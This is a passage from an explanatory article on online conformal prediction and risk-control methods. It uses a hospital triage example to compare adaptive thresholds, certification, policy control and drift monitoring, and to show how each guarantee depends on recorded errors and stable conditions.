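average error − target = (last threshold − first threshold) / (step × *T*).

If the threshold can only move within a fixed range, the average error rate after *T* questions differs from the target by at most range / (step × *T*). With a range of 1 and a step of 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1 after 1,000 questions and 0.01 after 10,000. A hospital with a 5% target could therefore see errors on up to 15% of the first 1,000 questions but no more than 6% of the first 10,000. In both cases, the software makes at most 100 more errors than the target allows.

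The proof assumes nothing about the questions, which could change every day or come from someone trying to make the software fail. But it does require that an error be impossible at the most cautious setting, so that the threshold comes back down, and certain at the most permissive setting, so that it goes back up. These conditions keep the threshold from moving more than one step past either end of its range. Gibbs and Candès studied software that gives a set of possible answers, where an error is a set that leaves out the right one. This software meets both conditions because its most cautious setting gives every possible answer and its most permissive setting gives none.

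The hospital software meets only the condition at the cautious end, because answering every question doesn't guarantee an error. The upper limit on errors still holds, since it needs only that condition, but the threshold can fall far below zero, where lowering it further has no effect. After 10,000 questions without an error, the threshold would have fallen by 5. If the questions then became much harder, the software could make about 500 errors in a row before the rule began to restrain it. Stopping the threshold at zero prevents this and keeps the upper limit on errors.

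Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of how much share prices would swing each day, with a target error rate of 10% and a step of 0.005. They show four stocks, out of 12, for which a fixed setting clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, the error rate over each 500-day window differed from 10% by no more than would be expected from chance. The proof guarantees only that the gap stays within about 40 percentage points over a window that short. A larger step would tighten the guarantee but would also make the threshold jump between very cautious and very permissive settings.

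### The target becomes the error rate

Because the rule lowers the threshold after every success, it uses up any safety margin the system had. Suppose the hospital's threshold starts at a level where the software makes errors on 2% of questions, and the target is 5%. Over the next 1,000 questions, the software makes about 20 errors. It would take 50 to keep the threshold where it started, so the rule lowers it by about 0.3, or somewhat less if errors become more common as the threshold falls. The rule keeps lowering the threshold until the error rate reaches 5%, when the software makes 500 errors in every 10,000 questions instead of 200.

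A better model would not reduce the errors either, because the rule would let the software answer more questions until errors were back at 5%. That may be a good use of the improvement if nurses are scarce and the hospital chose 5% by weighing the drawbacks of each outcome, but it is a bad one if the hospital meant 5% as the worst rate it would tolerate. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, by Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), notes that ordinary calibration would only require the success rate to be at or above the target, and that matching the target is a by-product of this update.

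A hospital can protect its safety margin by setting a minimum threshold that the rule can't go below, like the hard dose limits in an insulin pump. The upper limit on errors still holds, because the minimum can only make the software more cautious than the rule alone would.

### Errors that nobody records

The rule can respond only to errors that someone records. If the hospital records half of the wrong answers, the rule holds the recorded rate at 5%, but the true rate settles at 10%. If it records one in five, the true rate settles at 25%. In general, the true rate settles at the target divided by the share of errors recorded, so selective labels bias this threshold as well as a hand-tuned one.

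The rule can also stop limiting errors altogether. Suppose that answering every question would produce errors on 8% of them, and the hospital records only half of those errors. The recorded rate can then never exceed 4%. If the target is higher than that, the rule keeps lowering the threshold until nurses see no questions, and the hospital's records still show an error rate below the target.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes a version of this problem in AI agents that look up documents and call software tools before they answer. An answer can look correct even though the agent relied on the wrong document. The total failure rate among accepted answers is the rate of visible failures plus the rate of failures hidden behind answers that look correct. Holding the visible rate at 5% does not limit the hidden rate.

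Random checks can supply the missing outcomes. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) consider software that never learns whether its own answers were right. On each case, it randomly chooses whether to give a set of answers or ask a person for the correct one. Over *T* cases, it refers a share of 1/*T*^(1/3) to a person, which is 10% of 1,000 cases or 1% of a million. The correct answer to a referred case shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that case.

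The proof limits the expected shortfall in correct sets to an amount that shrinks at the same rate. With 100 candidate thresholds, the limit is about 5 percentage points over a million cases, but more than 50 points over 1,000, which is too loose to guarantee much. The proof also assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a loop in which the software's answers change what people ask next.

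### Learning only from the option chosen

Often the operator learns how its choice turned out, but not how the alternatives would have turned out. Gollapudi and colleagues give the example of a ride-sharing company that decides which drivers to notify about a trip. Notifying more drivers makes a match more likely but annoys more of them. The company learns only whether one of the notified drivers took the trip.

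Their algorithm adjusts a number that sets the weight of success relative to cost. A failure raises the number and a success lowers it, by the same rule as before. The algorithm normally picks the option with the best balance of estimated cost and success. When the number reaches its upper limit, the algorithm must instead pick an option that is certain to succeed, such as notifying everyone. When the number falls to zero, the algorithm must pick an option that is certain to fail, such as notifying no one.

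The average success rate then stays close to the target over any long stretch, whatever happens. But the recommended range is wide, at 10 for a 90% target and a maximum cost of 1, so the company needs about ten times as many decisions as in the hospital example for an equally tight bound. The proof that costs stay low also assumes stable conditions.

Developers of similar algorithms usually cap the number instead of forcing the safe option. Gollapudi and colleagues used a simulation of 2,000 decisions with a 50% target to show why this fails. A cheap option always worked except between decisions 800 and 1,300, when it always failed. The capped algorithm kept choosing it because of its good record. Once the number hit the cap, further failures had no effect on it, so the algorithm never made up for them. The uncapped algorithm switched to the safe option whenever the number reached the limit,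 and recovered.

In a second test, the algorithms had to give each photograph a set of up to 100 labels, and the set had to include the right label for 80% of photographs. Gollapudi and colleagues then switched to photographs so difficult that only the full set of 100 was enough. The uncapped algorithm soon returned to 80% by giving all 100 labels most of the time, which met the target but gave the user no information.

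A safety system can't always use this method, since it may not have an option that is certain to succeed. An insulin pump, for example, has no action that is safe in every emergency. Deliberate failures would also be indefensible in a hospital. The method uses them to bring the success rate down to the target, so an operator who cares only about too many failures could leave them out and stop the number at zero. By the same sum as before, the limit on failures would still hold.

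Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, assume the software has slightly better information because it learns the right answer whenever its set contains that answer. It can then work out how every other threshold would have done. When the set misses the right answer, the software knows only that every stricter threshold would have missed it too. The algorithm picks thresholds at random, favouring those with better estimated results. The authors prove a limit on the error rate that holds with high probability, even if someone chooses each case in response to the software's past behaviour.

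On 50,000 images with 200 candidate thresholds, the error rate approached its 15% target both when conditions were stable and when the scoring changed over time. The sets were larger than those of a method that always sees the right answer. The guarantee is very loose for this number of images, because its main term alone allows an error rate of about 50%. Yang and colleagues suspect that a sharper proof is possible.

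### Certifying a threshold before using it

All these algorithms detect that a threshold is too permissive by making errors with it. *Conformal Selective Acting*, by Khosravi and Huo (2026), instead lets software use a threshold only after the evidence shows that it is safe. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows no more than 5% of the answers its language model releases to fail an automatic check of doses, drug conflicts and citations. The limit applies continuously, so a cluster of failures in the first 1,000 answers would breach the contract, however good the later average.

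The method works as follows:

1. The hospital lists candidate thresholds in advance (15 in the experiments) and gives each a score of 1.
2. The model drafts an answer to every question, and the automatic check runs on every draft, including those the hospital doesn't release.
3. Each threshold that would have released the draft has its score raised if the draft passed and lowered if it failed. A failure costs 19 times as much as a pass gains when the limit is 5%.
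4. A threshold becomes certified when its score reaches a fixed bar. The hospital uses the most permissive certified threshold, and releases nothing until there is one.

An unsafe threshold's score behaves like a gambler's money in a game with unfavourable odds. It tends to shrink, and the chance that it ever reaches 600 is at most 1 in 600, no matter how often the hospital checks. With 15 thresholds, each needing a score of 600 to be certified, the chance of ever certifying an unsafe one is at most 15 in 600, or 2.5%.

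This protection takes time because, with a 5% limit and the paper's default settings, a threshold needs about 2,300 passes in a row for its score to reach 600. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by starting the scores on records from before deployment. Their theorem allows the failure rate among released answers to exceed 5% by a margin that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. Some margin is unavoidable because the failure rate is 100% if the first released answer fails.

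The failure rate never exceeded the limit in 480 runs on eight sets of test questions. Khosravi and Huo also tested five models that kept training between batches of questions. The failure rate again stayed within the limit in all 100 runs, and the method released at least half the answers at the limits they focused on. But those runs reshuffled the output of only five training processes, after a burn-in period of 500 questions, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate deployments would be.

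The hardest test put the questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders, with ten runs of each:

| Method | Orders with a breach | Orders in which it released nothing | Runs with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 0 of 160 |
| Threshold set once from past data (conformal risk control) | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 36 of 160 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 135 of 160 |
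| Release everything | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 160 of 160 |

Khosravi and Huo write in their abstract that their method released answers in every setting, but in nine of these 16 it released none. In those nine, a hospital would be safe from the model's errors but would get no use from the model. Adaptive conformal inference did poorly partly because the test counted any excess over the target error rate as a breach, and an algorithm that steers towards a target will often be slightly above it.

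The proof assumes that more permissive thresholds are riskier and that a safe threshold stays safe. It covers only what the check can detect.

A more basic objection is that if the check takes milliseconds, the hospital could run it before releasing each answer and block every answer that fails. Certification is therefore most useful when the result arrives later, for example because a pharmacist reviews the answers overnight. But this takes a lot of the pharmacist's time, since the unreleased answers need review as well. Khosravi and Huo describe a version that checks only a random share of the answers, but it takes longer to certify a threshold.

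### When a new policy changes its own data

A software change often alters more than a threshold. A retrained model may recommend different treatments, and records collected under the old model then provide little evidence about the new one. *Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), starts from a policy (a rule that gives each possible action a probability) known to be safe and limits how far a new policy may move from it.

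The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the old policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the old policy chooses treatment A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the new policy reverses this. With β = 2, the cap cuts B from 90% to 20% and leaves A at 10%, so after rescaling, the software chooses A one third of the time and B two thirds. With β = 1, it chooses each treatment half the time. With β = 9, it matches the new policy, and with a very small β, it matches the old one.

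To choose β, the software estimates the risk of each mixture from old records. It gives more weight to actions that the mixture would take more often, and adds one imaginary record with the worst possible outcome. It starts from the safe policy and raises β until the estimated risk first exceeds the limit. It stops there because choosing the largest β that appears safe, even when a smaller one appears unsafe, would favour mixtures whose risk the records understate by chance.

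Prinster and colleagues proved that the expected risk is at most

α + max(α, *B* − α) × ε,

where α is the limit, *B* is the worst possible loss, and ε measures how much the choice of β depends on any single record. If α is 5%, *B* is 1 and replacing one record typically changes β by 2%, the expected risk is at most 6.9%. The proof requires exact weights, which take far too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

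In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated protein design task. With no limit on the share of unusable proposals, that share soon exceeded 80%. Limits set above 60% kept it lower and led to slightly better designs, because the model wasted fewer attempts. This is encouraging for research, where a failed proposal uses up only a test, but hospitals would not accept a 60% failure rate.

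A method with an expected risk of 5% can also leave one operator with a much higher risk. Suppose ten hospitals use the method, and chance differences in their records lead nine to policies with a 3% risk and one to a policy with a 23% risk. The average risk is still 5%. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim instead to restrict the chance that the chosen policy's risk exceeds the limit.

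Their method estimates the risk of every candidate policy, then calculates the most that any of these estimates is likely to understate the true risk. It adds that amount to every estimate as a safety margin and accepts only the candidates still below the limit. If none passes, the software returns to a policy already known to be safe. The margin has to cover all the candidates together because the software chooses among them after seeing the estimates.

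In a test on breast cancer diagnosis with a 4% limit on missed cancers, the software started with 50 records and added 20 in each round. Across 500 runs, the method had the lowest average risk of those tested, and individual runs met the limit about as often as intended. The proof applies only as the number of rounds approaches infinity. Even with no missed cancers, 50 records are too few to establish with 90% confidence that the miss rate is below 4%, so the good early results are evidence about this dataset that the proof does not guarantee elsewhere.

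A test on stock investment also updated the policy from the data it had collected. A test on safety questions instead used a fixed series of models, and one on medical answers never changed the model. These last two tests show that the safety margin works, but they don't test the feedback loop the method was designed for.

### On average, with high probability or at every moment

These guarantees differ in what they limit and when:

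| Method | What it limits | When the limit applies | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | Average error over all decisions | After many decisions | Someone records every error; a setting that rules errors out |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | Average failures | Over any long stretch | The outcome of the chosen option; an option certain to succeed |
| Yang and colleagues | Average error, with high probability | After many decisions | The right answer whenever the set contains it |
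| Conformal Selective Acting | Failure rate among released answers, with high probability | At every moment, with a margin that shrinks | A check on every draft; safe thresholds stay safe |
| Conformal policy control | Risk averaged over possible records | For each new policy | A safe first policy; stable cases |
| Guo and colleagues | Risk of the chosen policy, with high probability | For each new policy, after enough rounds | A safe fallback; stable cases |

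*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference weaker than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The difference matters most when errors cluster. With a step of 0.01, the hospital's threshold needs 106 consecutive errors to rise from 0 to 1. All 106 could happen in one afternoon, with the average error rate over 10,000 questions still on target. A step of 0.1 would cut this to 11 errors, but a single error would then raise the threshold by 0.095, sending many harmless questions to nurses.

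An average error rate can also hide a group that the software serves badly. Suppose 10,000 patients each ask one question, and 500 of them write in a language the software handles poorly. If it makes errors on 250 of those 500 questions and on 250 of the other 9,500, the overall error rate is 5%, but the rate is 50% for the smaller group and 2.6% for everyone else. A guarantee that holds at every moment wouldn't reveal this either, since the overall rate could be 5% all along.

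The hospital could run a separate threshold for each group, but small groups would wait a long time for protection. If a group sends 5% of the questions, the hospital must handle 200,000 questions before the bound for that group tightens to one percentage point. Yang and colleagues cite a method that covers many overlapping groups at once, but it requires the right answer for every case.

### When conditions change

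Adaptive conformal inference remains valid when conditions change, but it detects the change only through errors. Suppose a new drug comes into use, the error rate jumps to 20%, and the threshold has to rise by 0.3 to bring the rate back to 5%. The threshold rises by an average of 0.0015 per question at first, then more slowly as errors become rarer. The hospital's threshold would need well over 200 questions to adjust, and patients would receive dozens of wrong answers in the meantime.

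Conformal Selective Acting has the opposite problem. The basic method never withdraws a certificate, even though one issued before the new drug may no longer be true. Khosravi and Huo offer a version that cancels all certificates at fixed intervals. They suggest doing this every 200 to 500 questions when the model changes quickly, and estimate that recertifying a threshold takes 100 to 400 questions. In a fast-changing hospital, the software could therefore spend much of its time releasing nothing.

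Conformal policy control and the method of Guo and colleagues allow the software's actions to change but assume that the mix of patients and their response to each action stay the same. That assumption fails if a new disease appears or if patients learn to rephrase their questions to get an answer.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers*, by Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), describes a system in which reviewers label a random sample of recent cases. From these labels, the software calculates an upper bound on its current error rate that, with high probability, holds at all times. If the bound exceeds the limit, the software stops acting alone and passes cases to people while the operator restores an earlier version or retrains the model. Because the sample is random, the bound stays valid whatever caused the error rate to change.

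The method had almost no safety violations on two sets of images, one of them tissue slides from different hospitals, and on one simulated stream. It requires continuing work from reviewers. Even by the simplest calculation, they must check 59 cases without finding an error to show with 95% confidence that the recent error rate is below 5%, and a bound that holds at all times requires more. Reviewers can also sample each group of patients separately, which would expose the 50% error rate in the hospital example, but every group then needs its own sample.
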